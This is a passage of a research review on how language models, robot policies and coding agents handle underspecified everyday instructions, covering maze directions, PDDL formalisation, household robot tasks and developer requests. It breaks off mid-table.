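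The other measure may also be unreliable. In the same study, Balepur and colleagues had a GPT-4o agent follow the same plans, and its success predicted which plan would help a person no better than the preferences did, with accuracy again below 63%. So the 19 messages that passed only with the simulated listener may or may not have helped human searchers. Perhaps the raters were wrong about them, and a person in a corridor needs only "up to the barrel, then right".

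### Changing the translator or changing the speaker

Zhou and colleagues conclude that translators should learn to "recover intent from verbose human directives" so that speakers don't have to adapt. They call the two groups of messages a double dissociation, meaning that each measure can be high while the other is low. This is evidence that the translator and the raters respond to different features, but it is much weaker evidence about which side should change, because the study never changed the translator or its prompt.

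"Recover intent" is also a broad description of the translator's task. The speaker's intent, getting the partner to the treasure, was always clear, but the translator has to recover the route from an imperfect description. It could do that with the layout in its prompt, for instance by treating "up 3" as an estimate and looking for an opening after about three squares. It could do little with a message such as "top-left corner" unless it planned the whole route itself, which would make the message unnecessary. A better translator is therefore a plausible remedy for direction overload and overcomplicated conditions, but a poor one for the two types of failure in which the message lacks information.

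Two experiments would test the conclusion. The first would keep the 1,200 messages and either replace the translator or tell it to convert step counts into landmarks before planning. The second would keep the translator and ask new writers to end each move at something visible. If the first raised the success of long messages as much as the second did, people would have little reason to adapt their phrasing. No one appears to have run either experiment or repeated the maze study with another model. The translator came from the DeepSeek R1 family, released in January 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may already be smaller.

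Newer models may still do poorly in mazes, though. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that a frontier model, like a small open one, had trouble with partly visible mazes. In its reasoning, the frontier model concentrated on its current position and neglected the moves it had already made. The researchers suspect that training on maths and code does not carry over to navigating mazes. In Zhou and colleagues' design, a separate planner chooses the moves, so a stronger translator might still help. But a system that used one language model for both translation and planning could fail even when the directions were clear.

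The closest thing to a test with a different translating step comes from street navigation. *GROKE* (Shami, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows written directions through a digital street map. One language-model agent splits the directions into sub-goals, each a single move such as going forward or turning left, and picks out the landmarks. The software then matches the landmarks to named places on the map. A second agent works on one sub-goal at a time. It sees only the stretch of street ahead and moves on once it judges the current sub-goal complete.

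This design handles long directions roughly as Zhou and colleagues recommend. People don't have to change how they write directions, and a sub-goal such as "Go straight to the bank" ends at the bank instead of after a set number of steps. Shami and colleagues report that the design cut navigation error by 68.5% compared with simple baselines. They also found that the system did much better when it received the map as structured text instead of a grid. With the best format, it reached the destination 74% of the time. These results are evidence that changes to the machine's side can improve performance while the human wording stays the same. They don't replicate the maze study, because the baselines followed simple rules or sampled moves and did not include a translator like Zhou and colleagues'.

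Shami and colleagues built their system to judge directions, and they treat a failed attempt as a sign that the directions may be ambiguous or incomplete. In the maze results, however, a developer who used the simulated listener to filter directions, with a cutoff of 70% success, would throw away 15 messages that people had rated as helpful.

Zhou and colleagues also present the choice between better translators and adapted speakers as sharper than their evidence suggests. The good example they print is long, ordinary English that wasn't written for a machine, and the translator handled it well because its moves end at walls and boxes. The same reference points seem to help human listeners who lose their way. Speakers would have to make some effort to name a landmark at each turn, but the same advice could help someone giving directions to a stranger.

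## Planning problems described in everyday and in formal language

Zhou and colleagues did not compare different wordings of the same directions. Planning researchers can make that comparison more easily because they already have an exact formal version of each problem and can write descriptions that follow it closely or loosely.

The standard notation is the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The *domain file* holds the general rules. It lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the available actions. Each action has *preconditions* (facts that must hold before it) and *effects* (facts that it makes true or false). The *problem file* lists the objects, the goal and the facts true at the start.

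A common test case is BlocksWorld, in which a robot arm moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks on a table. In PDDL, picking up a block from the table looks like this:

```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (arm-empty) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (arm-empty))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x))))
```

Here `?x` stands for any block, and a block is *clear* if it has nothing on top of it and is not in the arm. Now suppose that a blue block sits on a red one, with a green block beside them, and somebody wants a tower with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and red on top. The problem file would be:

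```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects red green blue)
  (:init (arm-empty) (clear green) (clear blue)
         (on blue red) (on-table red) (on-table green))
  (:goal (and (on-table green) (on blue green) (on red blue))))
```

A stiff template turns each fact into a phrase:

> "At the start: arm-empty, green is clear, blue is clear, blue is on red, red is on the table, green is on the table. Goal: green is on the table, blue is on green, red is on blue."

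Someone speaking naturally might say:

> "There's a blue block sitting on a red one, and a green one next to them. Could you make one tower, green at the bottom, then blue, then red?"

The natural request leaves out that the arm is empty and that the green and blue blocks are clear. A person infers this without noticing, but a conventional planner treats any fact missing from the starting list as false. If the translator omits `(arm-empty)`, no action is possible, because every action requires the arm to be either empty or holding a block. If it omits `(clear green)`, the arm can never put anything on the green block. Either way, the planner reports that the problem has no solution, although four moves would solve it.

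### Planning and formalising

A language model can handle such a request in two ways. As a *planner*, it writes the moves itself. As a *formaliser*, it translates the request into PDDL, and a conventional planning program searches for the moves.

The program's plan will solve the problem in the file, but the file may not describe the one the speaker meant. If the formaliser swaps red and green in the goal, the program returns a valid plan for building the wrong tower. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found that model-written problem files could pass every automatic check, including a language model's review, and still fail to match the reference version. Most of their runs used GPT-4.1 mini, but they report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

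*Reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, have also made the line between the two roles less clear. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three such models to formalise scheduling problems, logic puzzles and BlocksWorld. In 85% of them, the model did some of the solving in its working before it wrote the program, despite instructions not to. Most programs then computed the answer again, but 9% took at least part of the answer from the working, including any mistakes. When the researchers hid the problem's values until the program ran, nearly all of this solving disappeared and accuracy did not fall, so the models could formalise without solving first.

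### The same problems at three levels of naturalness

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (December 2024), Huang and Zhang tested how much the wording of a description matters. They used 100 BlocksWorld problems and 100 problems from Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. For each set, they prepared three kinds of description. *Heavily templated* descriptions render the PDDL almost word for word. *Moderately templated* descriptions use ordinary sentences but still state the conditions for each action. *Natural* descriptions give the general rules and leave out what a human reader would infer. GPT-4o drafted the natural descriptions, and the researchers checked them by hand.

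As formalisers, the models had to write both PDDL files from scratch. A plan counted as correct only if it reached the goal under the original files. The table shows correct plans out of 100 for three of the models. The paper's current version includes reasoning models from January 2025, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and role | BlocksWorld, natural | BlocksWorld, moderate | BlocksWorld, heavy | Logistics, natural | Logistics, moderate | Logistics, heavy |
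|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formaliser | 60 | 67 | 89 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| o3-mini, formaliser | 68 | 70 | 94 | 7 | 39 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1, formaliser | 81 | 75 | 84 | 9 | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, planner | 33 | 35 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, planner | 87 | 87 | 96 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, planner | 91 | 85 | 86 | 12 | 22 | 22 |

Huang and Zhang conclude that all the models did better as the text came closer to PDDL. For most of the formalisers, this is right. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, went from 0 correct plans with natural text to 80 with the heavy template. (Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters produced no usable PDDL at any level.)

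The planners' results on BlocksWorld don't fit the conclusion. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the heavy template than with natural text, and DeepSeek-R1 got its best score, 91, with natural text. A model has to work out which tower the speaker wants to produce a correct plan, so DeepSeek-R1 nearly always recovered the intent from everyday prose. GPT-4o had trouble with natural wording mainly when it had to translate it into formal notation.

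The templated sets also used a single description of the rules for all 100 problems, while the natural sets used 100 different descriptions. A model that misread one sentence of a template could repeat the mistake on all 100 problems, so the templated scores depend heavily on one wording.

### Two explanations for the gap

Huang and Zhang offer two possible causes. The first is that a template is easy to match to PDDL piece by piece, whereas models must first pick the objects and facts out of prose. The second is that natural text leaves out facts such as "clear", which the models then fail to supply.

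Their data give some support to each explanation. In a version of BlocksWorld with nonsense names, where blocks "crave" each other and the arm's emptiness is called "harmony", the small model Gemma 2 9B formalised the heavily templated text correctly 99 times out of 100, but it got only 3 of the natural descriptions of ordinary blocks right. Common sense about blocks can't have helped with the nonsense version, so the model must have been matching the template. In support of the other explanation, 18 of the 20 GPT-4o failures the researchers examined on natural BlocksWorld text had errors in the problem file, which states the starting facts.

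The moderate template allows a rough comparison of the two causes because in BlocksWorld it still states every starting fact. GPT-4o lost 22 points between the heavy and the moderate template, and only seven more between the moderate template and natural text. O3-mini lost 24 points and then two. Most of the loss in BlocksWorld therefore occurred while the starting facts were still stated, which favours the first cause. The comparison is rough because the moderate template also leaves some effects to be inferred, such as that the hand is no longer empty after picking up a block.

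In Logistics, the large losses came at the second step, where DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73 to 9. The planning program found a plan for 51 of its natural problems, but 42 of those plans were wrong. Missing preconditions could produce this result because they allow invalid actions, such as loading a package onto a truck in another city, whereas missing starting facts block valid plans. In a sample of GPT-4o's failures on natural Logistics text, 17 of 20 had wrong preconditions.

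Two further versions of each description would separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of template wording. One would keep the template but delete the facts that people leave unsaid, and the other would keep the natural prose but add those facts, for example "The arm is empty, and there's nothing on the blue or green blocks." If the missing facts cause the errors, models should do badly on the shortened template and well on the expanded prose. If the errors come from not matching the template, models should still do badly on the expanded prose. Huang and Zhang did not run this test. It would also show whether users can simply add the missing facts, which is much easier than learning to write in a template.

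### Reasoning models since then

In the original study, the gap on BlocksWorld was small for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. As a formaliser, it scored 81 with natural text and 84 with the heavy template, a difference that could be due to chance. Later studies changed other things about the task, so they provide only indirect evidence on the question.

Models have clearly become better at formalising problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct PDDL every time for moderately templated problems with up to 100 blocks, though the researchers supplied the domain file, which Huang and Zhang's models had to write. When the models had to plan directly, all of those tested fell to 20% accuracy or less at 30 blocks.

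Informal human wording also seems to be a smaller obstacle than it used to be. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL and did not see the domain files. PDDL could express only half of the 90 goals, and for the rest the correct answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly. With an early prompt, the models often invented formal goals for the inexpressible ones, until the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might not be expressible. This task is narrower than Huang and Zhang's, because the models wrote only the goal and were given the rules and a list of objects.

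*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing missing facts. Its descriptions name the actions and give the starting positions and the goal, but leave out all preconditions and effects. The system writes the PDDL, runs it through a syntax checker and a planning program, has a separately prompted language model judge whether the resulting plan makes sense, and revises. It produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 74.5% for models that planned directly and at most 45.3% for earlier formalising methods, which the researchers had adapted for the test. So a system that can check its work can now supply most of what such descriptions leave out. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a pipeline with a component that looks for missing starting facts, such as "arm-empty", and adds them.

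Filling gaps is also risky, because the model may add something the speaker did not mean. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared models' formal descriptions of games and open-ended situations with reference versions and found that every model tended to add structure rather than leave it out.

High scores on familiar problems can also drop sharply when constraints are added. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash formalised the nonsense version of BlocksWorld with 100% correctness, but with only 31% when the problems had extra constraints. Its correctness as a planner fell from 88% to 25%.

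Models can plan badly even when a prose brief contains all the information they need. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave models written briefs that spelled out every requirement and effect. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but at most 40% when agents acted step by step. The agents rarely checked the current situation, and most of their failures ended with an action that the rules did not allow.

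The gap between natural and templated text has therefore probably narrowed for small, familiar problems. It may still be large on harder tasks, because none of these studies repeats the comparison of three levels of naturalness on Logistics, where the gap was widest.

Jiang and colleagues also question whether the standard tests measure the right thing. Most of these tests pair each line of text with a line of PDDL, but people often describe large situations briefly. A warehouse worker might refer to "the first 10,000 carts", a complete description that takes thousands of lines in PDDL. Models that wrote out all the lines became less reliable as the problems grew, and they could not finish a sandwich-making problem with 1,000 children to serve. The researchers had more success when the model wrote a short Python program to generate the PDDL.

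### Pseudo-code and controlled language

If models handle text better when it resembles formal notation, users could write that way themselves. They could use *pseudo-code*, which has the layout of a program without its strict syntax, or a *controlled language*, which is a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar.

*PromptMN* (2026), which proposes keywords for annotating ordinary prompts, summarises two studies of pseudo-code. In the first, handwritten pseudo-code raised classification accuracy by 7 to 16 points out of 100 (measured by F1 score) compared with plain instructions, but the models were small and are now old. In the second, researchers trained models to turn a plain instruction into pseudo-code before answering it. This improved instruction-following by 8% to 21% across 12 benchmarks, and users did not have to change how they wrote. Pseudo-code can therefore be useful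 even if users never see it, as a form of the automatic rewriting that developers also apply to other requests.

Formal input still helps some weak models. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners* (2025) reports that the small model Gemma 4 12B did better on Logistics with PDDL prompts than with zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked example, or one-shot prompts, which contain one.

Strong models can solve planning problems written in PDDL, but they don't process it as a conventional planner does. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 difficult PDDL problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, the conventional planner was unaffected, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped to 231 and GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. The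 models were evidently using the everyday meanings of words like "drive" and "truck". Replacing those words with compact codes to suit the model would therefore make the task harder for it.

More detailed instructions don't always help either. *CP-Agent* (2025) describes a system that turns plain-language puzzles into constraint programs, which state the conditions a solution must meet. A short prompt outperformed an earlier version of 800 lines. Using the short prompt, and able to run and correct their programs, six models solved between 80% and 100% of the problems. Both prompts were developers' instructions to the system, and the users' descriptions were in ordinary language throughout.

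Controlled languages put more of the work on the user. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) proposes one for prompts, with precise grammar and semantic rules meant to remove ambiguity. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that any controlled language is effectively a formal language. It may look like English, but its users must learn what they are allowed to write. In return, software can check the text against the rules, which is the advantage Dijkstra claimed for formal notation.

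In the game-testing set-up of Balyo and colleagues, an expert writes the domain file once for each game and revises it only when the game changes substantially. Software reads the starting facts directly from the game, so nobody has to remember to state that something is "clear". The tester writes only the goal, in ordinary words, and the model translates it.

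## Household tasks requested of robots

Balyo and colleagues kept translation and planning separate, but many robot arms now work without that division. They use a *vision-language-action policy*, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements, many times a second. Usually no intermediate text shows how the policy interpreted the instruction, so an observer can judge the interpretation only by what the arm does.

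Developers mostly build these policies from a *vision-language model*, a language model that also accepts images. They train it further to produce robot actions, as *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes. The training data are recordings of, for example, a person steering a robot arm by remote control to put an apple in a bowl. Each recording has a command, such as "put apple in bowl", and the policy learns to make similar movements when given similar images and words.

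Those commands are very repetitive. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, examined five collections that developers use to train or test such policies. In each, fewer than 2% of the instructions had distinct wording. The kitchen collection RT-1 has more than 3.7 million instructions but only 577 different sentences, built from 49 different words. Those words don't include "the", "put", "not" or "if". The only words they share with the office worker's request for her parcel are "from", "on", "left" and "door".

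Commands with several steps are common in these collections, but fewer than 2% of commands contain a negation or a condition. Commands repeat largely because the collections include many recorded attempts at the same one. Wanna and colleagues' audit shows how much everyday requests differ from what the policies have learned, but they did not test whether narrow language makes policies fail.

### How people ask for a task

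For *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (October 2026), Xu and Wu first collected requests from 50 college students with no experience of robotics. Each student watched videos of a simulated robot arm completing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting food by colour. For each task, the students had to work out what the robot's user had wanted and write how they would ask another person for it, which produced 750 requests in total.

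Xu and Wu describe each task as a series of moves, each with an action, an object and a destination. They then check how a request expresses these parts. A part may be missing, named directly, or described in a way that the listener must resolve by looking at the scene. Three measures follow:

> Coverage = parts mentioned in any way ÷ all parts
>
> Groundedness = parts named directly ÷ all parts
>
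> Decomposition = moves expressed separately ÷ all moves

In an invented example, a mug and a bowl belong in the left crate, by the sink, and a bottle belongs in the right crate. The task has three moves with three parts each, or nine parts in total.

| Request | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug in the left crate, then put the bowl in the left crate, then put the bottle in the right crate." | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
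| "Put the mug and the bowl in the crate by the sink, and put the bottle away." | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| "I need room on this table." | 0/9 = 0.00 | 0/9 = 0.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The second request omits the bottle's destination, so it loses one part in coverage. It describes the crate by its position for both the mug and the bowl, so it loses two more parts in groundedness. It also combines the mug and the bowl in one phrase, so it expresses two moves separately instead of three.

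The students' requests grew much more slowly than the tasks did:

| Moves in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Decomposition is always 1.00 for a single move, and it falls the most, as people stopped listing moves and used phrases such as "all the black objects". If there are five black objects on the table, "Put all the black objects in the bin" has a decomposition of 0.20, but a person looking at the table needs no further information. Low decomposition is therefore different from underspecification, although Xu and Wu treat both as information that the policy has to recover.

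The choice of tasks also contributed to the fall. When a task had several moves that no common rule covered, 63% of requests listed the moves one by one. When a rule such as "sort by colour" covered them, only 12% did. The benchmark has only three multi-move tasks without such a rule, all involving a Rubik's cube and a banana, and all three were among the 15. So a common rule covered the moves in every demonstrated task with three or more, and the results don't show how people would ask for five unrelated chores.

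Xu and Wu asked for requests addressed to another person because people may adapt their wording to what they think a robot can do. Scalise, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had already found such adaptation in *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication*, which asked online workers to instruct a robot butler to clear cups from a table. At first, many gave a goal, such as placing all the cups in the tray. After reading about the robot's limits, they shifted almost entirely to listing every cup in order. These lists helped the robot's planning software find a workable plan faster, but giving them tired the workers.

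With 24 objects on the table, a new group of workers still preferred to describe groups of objects or give a partial order, even after reading about the robot's limits. Full lists became more common only when Scalise and colleagues explained which kinds of language they wanted, and even then they were half as common as in the smaller scenes. People can write for the machine, but they become less willing to as the task grows. Xu and Wu's students also left the most for the listener to work out when the task was large.

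### What the missing information costs

Xu and Wu then tested three policies on the 120 simulated tasks of *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an arm picks up, stacks, turns and sorts household objects. Two of them, π0.5 and π0-FAST, are vision-language-action policies. The third, Cosmos3-Edge, generates its movements together with a predicted video of what will happen next. All three learned from the same recordings of real robots, so none had trained on the benchmark's simulated scenes.

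For each task, the researchers prepared one machine-oriented instruction that named every action, object and destination in forms common in the policies' training data. A language model wrote the other versions, each leaving a particular kind of information implicit. Another twenty participants could hardly tell the model's requests from students' requests, picking out the human one 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

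Xu and Wu use the term *information gap* for the part of a task that an instruction leaves the policy to infer. They measure its effect as the drop in success rate from the full instruction. The table gives the results for π0.5, the best of the three policies, with 10 attempts per task and wording. The last two rows cover only tasks with several moves, where π0.5 succeeded 23.5% of the time with the full instruction, so their drops start from a lower success rate than those in the other rows.

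| What the instruction does | Example | Full instruction | This wording | Cost in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes things through the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container." | 38.0% | 35.2% | 2.8 | 7% |
| States the outcome, not the action | "The banana should be in the bowl." | 38.0% | 33.5% | 4.5 | 12% |
| Omits objects or destinations | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away." | 38.0% | 26.9% | 11.1 | 29% |
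| States only a wider aim | "I want the objects sorted by color." | 38.0% | 22.8% | 15.2 | 40% |
| Groups moves in one phrase | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin..." | 23.5% | 15.9% | 7.6 | 32% |
| Describes objects collectively | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin..." | 23.5% | 13.1% | 10.4 | 44% |

Stating only an aim lowered the success rate by the most percentage points, but collective descriptions lowered it slightly more relative to the baseline. This second comparison is approximate, because the 23.5% baseline averages all 56 tasks with several moves, and only 50 of them had a collective version. Still, collective descriptions hurt the policy about as much as stating a wider aim instead of the goal, even though they tell a person looking at the table everything they need to know.

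Scene-dependent descriptions lower performance by only 2.8 points, partly because the category is broad. Xu and Wu count "in the left bin" as direct and "in the bin on the left" as scene-dependent, a difference unlikely to matter much. The average combines such trivial rewordings with harder cases, so it may understate the difficulty of descriptions that require real searching.

The drops in success from single changes in phrasing also understate the effect of everyday requests on the policy, because people leave several things implicit at once. For tasks with an obvious overall purpose, such as clearing away toys, 55% of the students' requests stated an aim and 69% described the objects collectively. When an instruction did both, π0.5 succeeded 4.3% of the time, and 2.9% if the instruction also omitted references to particular objects and places. Both success rates cover all 50 tasks with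 a collective version, including those people would not naturally describe this way.

A person might also fail some of these requests. "I need room on this table" does not specify whether the toys belong in the box or on the shelf, but the simulator accepts only the outcome the task defines. Xu and Wu do not report how often a person would choose that outcome from the same words, so it is unclear how much of the 15.2 points comes from poor intent recovery and how much from requests that allow several outcomes.

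Even with the full instruction, π0.5 failed 62% of the time, so information missing from the request does not explain most of its failures.

### When one word changes the result

Xu and Wu kept the wording of the full instruction fixed to measure the effect of missing information. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) also studied π0.5, but they changed the words and kept the goal. Their version of the model had trained on a different set of simulated tasks. It turned on a stove every time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" in another task lowered the model's success rate by 56 points.

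Such cases are extreme, because Watts and Cui searched for them. In their broader tests, convoluted rewordings that left out no information cut success from 97% to 47% on tasks from the policy's training set. On other tasks, success was 52% with the standard wording and 48% with the convoluted one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Watts and Cui suggest that the policy uses language only where training has taught it to, so its steadiness on unfamiliar tasks is not necessarily a good sign. They cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which policies repeated a memorised movement whatever the instruction was, so neither paraphrases nor nonsense reduced their success.

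Something similar may have happened in Xu and Wu's tests. π0.5 succeeded in 18.8% of attempts with instructions that, under their scoring, stated no action, object or destination. That was half its success rate with full instructions. If a scene holds one banana and one bowl, a policy trained on many examples of fruit going into bowls may put the banana in the bowl without understanding the request. Runs with an empty or unrelated instruction would show how often this happens, but Xu and Wu report none.

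### Complete instructions that still fail

In Xu and Wu's maze study, spelling out every step was the best wording, but the robot still succeeded in less than a quarter of attempts on tasks with several moves. They use the term *execution gap* for the shortfall that remains even when an instruction leaves nothing out. To study it, they kept the complete list of commands the same and changed only how the policy received it.

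Suppose the task is to stack three cubes on a fourth. In the first condition, the policy gets all three commands at the start. In the second, it first gets only "Stack the blue cube on the red cube." The software sends the next command when the simulator detects that the blue cube is in place, or when the time for that step runs out. The third condition adds a pause between commands in which the gripper opens and the arm returns to its starting position, while the cubes stay where they are.

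Sending the commands one at a time helped all three policies, especially π0-FAST, which had the largest gain, from 8.2% to 19.5%. The commands contained the same information in both conditions, so missing information cannot explain the gain. Xu and Wu attribute the gain to training on short commands that mostly describe a single move.

Returning the arm to its starting position raised success by a further 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge. Xu and Wu suggest that a policy receives its second command with the arm in a position it has rarely encountered at the start of a task, and that the reset restores a familiar view. But the reset also opens the gripper and moves the arm away from the objects, so it might help simply by releasing a bad grasp.

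Neither change is ready for household use. Xu and Wu present the reset as a way to test the policy, and the one-at-a-time condition relied on a simulator that detected exactly when each move was complete. In a kitchen, the robot would have to detect this itself, or its owner would have to break the task into steps, supervise each one and issue the next command.

### Vague references in conversation

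In some household robots, a language model plans a task by writing a list of steps, which the robot's other software carries out. In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) tested how such planners perform when people refer to things indirectly. A *referring expression* is a word or phrase that picks out an object. "The potato" is explicit, while "it" and "the heated one" are implicit, because the listener needs the earlier conversation to know what they refer to.

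The benchmark has 2,700 examples in a simulated home. The language model GPT-4o-mini turned simple instructions into multi-turn conversations. The examples span nine levels of difficulty, which combine three levels of vagueness with three kinds of conversation. At the *explicit* level, the speaker names the objects throughout. At the *mixed* level, the final instruction is vague but the earlier turns name the objects. At the *implicit* level, vague expressions replace all the names except the first. The three kinds of conversation are those that are complete, those that contain a confusing name (such as a family member called Mrs. Rose in a home with a rose), and those that have both a confusing name and missing details.

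In one example, a user decides to make a baked potato and, after some talk about butter and spices, asks the robot to "put a heated one in the sink". A planner fetched a plate, although it had succeeded when the user said "potato".

Vague references reduced success for all the planners in the benchmark, by 7.4 to 36.9 points. With the small open model LLaMA 3.1 8B and complete conversations, success fell from 46.9% at the explicit level to 30.1% at the mixed level and 22.1% at the implicit level. Even when every object was named, including the conversation lowered the same planner's success by nearly 11 points, from 57.7% with the explicit final instruction alone. Confusing names and missing details made little further difference.

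Jiang, Zhou and Yang divide the failures into *object omissions*, where the planner does not identify the right object, and *execution errors*, where it identifies the object but does not produce a complete plan. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, omissions rose from 22.6% of attempts at the explicit level to 53.9% at the implicit level, while execution errors fell from 30.5% to 24.0%. Omissions were the main problem, and their rise left fewer attempts in which the planner had the right object and could make an execution error. Among those attempts, execution errors rose from 39% to 52%, so planning also got worse.

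The models could often work out a vague reference when asked about it directly, so the researchers conclude that planning interferes with understanding. They propose a remedy called *task-oriented context cognition*, in which the model first reads the conversation and rewrites the request as a short, explicit instruction, then plans from that instruction. In the potato example, the instruction should be something like "Heat the potato and put it in the sink."

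For LLaMA 3.1 8B, this raised success by 6.5 points on average, more than warning the model about vagueness, asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples. It lowered success for one model, DeepSeekMath 7B, which its developers had trained mainly for mathematics. In complete conversations, the remedy changed LLaMA 3.1 8B's results as follows:

| References | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
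|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 46.9% | 59.0% | 12.1 |
| Mixed | 30.1% | 33.6% | 3.5 |
| Implicit | 22.1% | 29.3% | 7.2 |

Rewriting helped most with explicit instructions, which had no vagueness to remove. For these, deleting the earlier conversation worked almost as well, giving 57.7% success, so much of the benefit seems to come from shortening the planner's input. Rewriting also helped with vague references, cutting omissions at the implicit level from 53.9% to 40.1%, but the difference in success between explicit and implicit requests grew from 24.8 to 29.7 points.

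Two features of the benchmark limit how far these numbers apply today. Most of the models were small models from 2024, which the researchers chose because a mobile robot can carry only limited computing power. Larger and newer models may do much better. Some of the vague wording is also artificial. One conversation replaces "pen" with "writing instrument", which a tired person at a desk would be unlikely to say.

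### What the robots' failures imply about language models

Watts and Cui find that policies made by further training language models on robot recordings do not inherit the original models' tolerance for rewording. A policy's failure at "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" therefore does not show that language models can't understand the sentence. General models handle a similar expansion well in text, as Gemini 3 Flash did when it formalised large block problems.

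Some of the performance lost to rewording also seems recoverable. *CoBoVLA* cites an experiment in which training on paraphrases removed nearly all of that loss for one policy on one set of tasks. If a few more phrasings can do that, the narrow range of commands in training explains the loss better than any basic limit on what the model can learn. A reworded instruction may also have some effect on the robot even when it fails the task. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that paraphrases made three policies fail, although traces of the correct task were still detectable in the movements they predicted.

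The robot studies show that a system can lack an ability that its underlying language model once had, or shows when asked a direct question. A buyer therefore can't assume that a robot will understand ordinary requests just because a chatbot built on the same model is fluent.

An unmodified language model could split "Can you clear the table?" into single commands before passing them to the robot's policy. Xu and Wu did not test this, but their one-at-a-time condition approximates a language model that splits every request correctly. Such a model would more than double π0-FAST's success rate on tasks with several moves, but four out of five attempts would still fail.

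## Bug reports and feature requests given to coding agents

People also leave a lot unsaid when they ask for changes to software. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with 1,229 tasks from two standard tests of such agents. Of the real requests, 88% gave little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the test tasks. About 87% of the real requests were casually worded, while 94% of the test tasks were formal.

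A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. Its actions are text, so unlike a robot, it does not have to turn words into movements. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test agents on past problems from real software projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood at the time. After the agent edits the code, the testing software runs checks that the agent has not seen, and the agent solves the task only if its code passes all of them.

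The real requests come from a collection of recorded sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers opted in to the recording, so they are early adopters and may not be typical users. By September 2026, the collection had almost 18,000 sessions. Kim and colleagues used an earlier snapshot and kept only the first request in each session, and only if it asked for new code or a bug fix. More than half of the 1,589 remaining requests were not the developer's own words, including 523 that were plans written by the coding agent Claude Code.

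The 88% figure therefore describes only what developers type at the start of a session, and the agent can learn more later. Sessions usually last several turns, and Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. The excluded plans probably also contained more detail than the typed requests.

Sparse requests are not always short. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the average of 1,672 in the standard test with the shortest requests, out of four compared. Kim and colleagues count pasted error messages as part of the problem statement, so a developer can include a page of output and still not say what the program should do instead.

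### One task in several variants

To separate information from wording, Kim and colleagues sorted the content of each description into types. A bug report can contain a problem statement, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, environment details (such as software versions) and additional information, such as dates or links. A feature request can contain the requested feature, the motivation for it and additional information.

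GPT-5.4 labeled each line of a description as one of these types without rewriting it, so the researchers could remove one type and leave the others alone. In a separate step, the model reworded the text in the style of the real requests but kept code, error messages and file paths as they were. The code and the hidden checks stayed the same. The final set has 381 tasks, of which 192 are bug fixes and 189 are feature requests.

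Here is an invented bug report in four variants:

| Variant | Description given to the agent |
|---|---|
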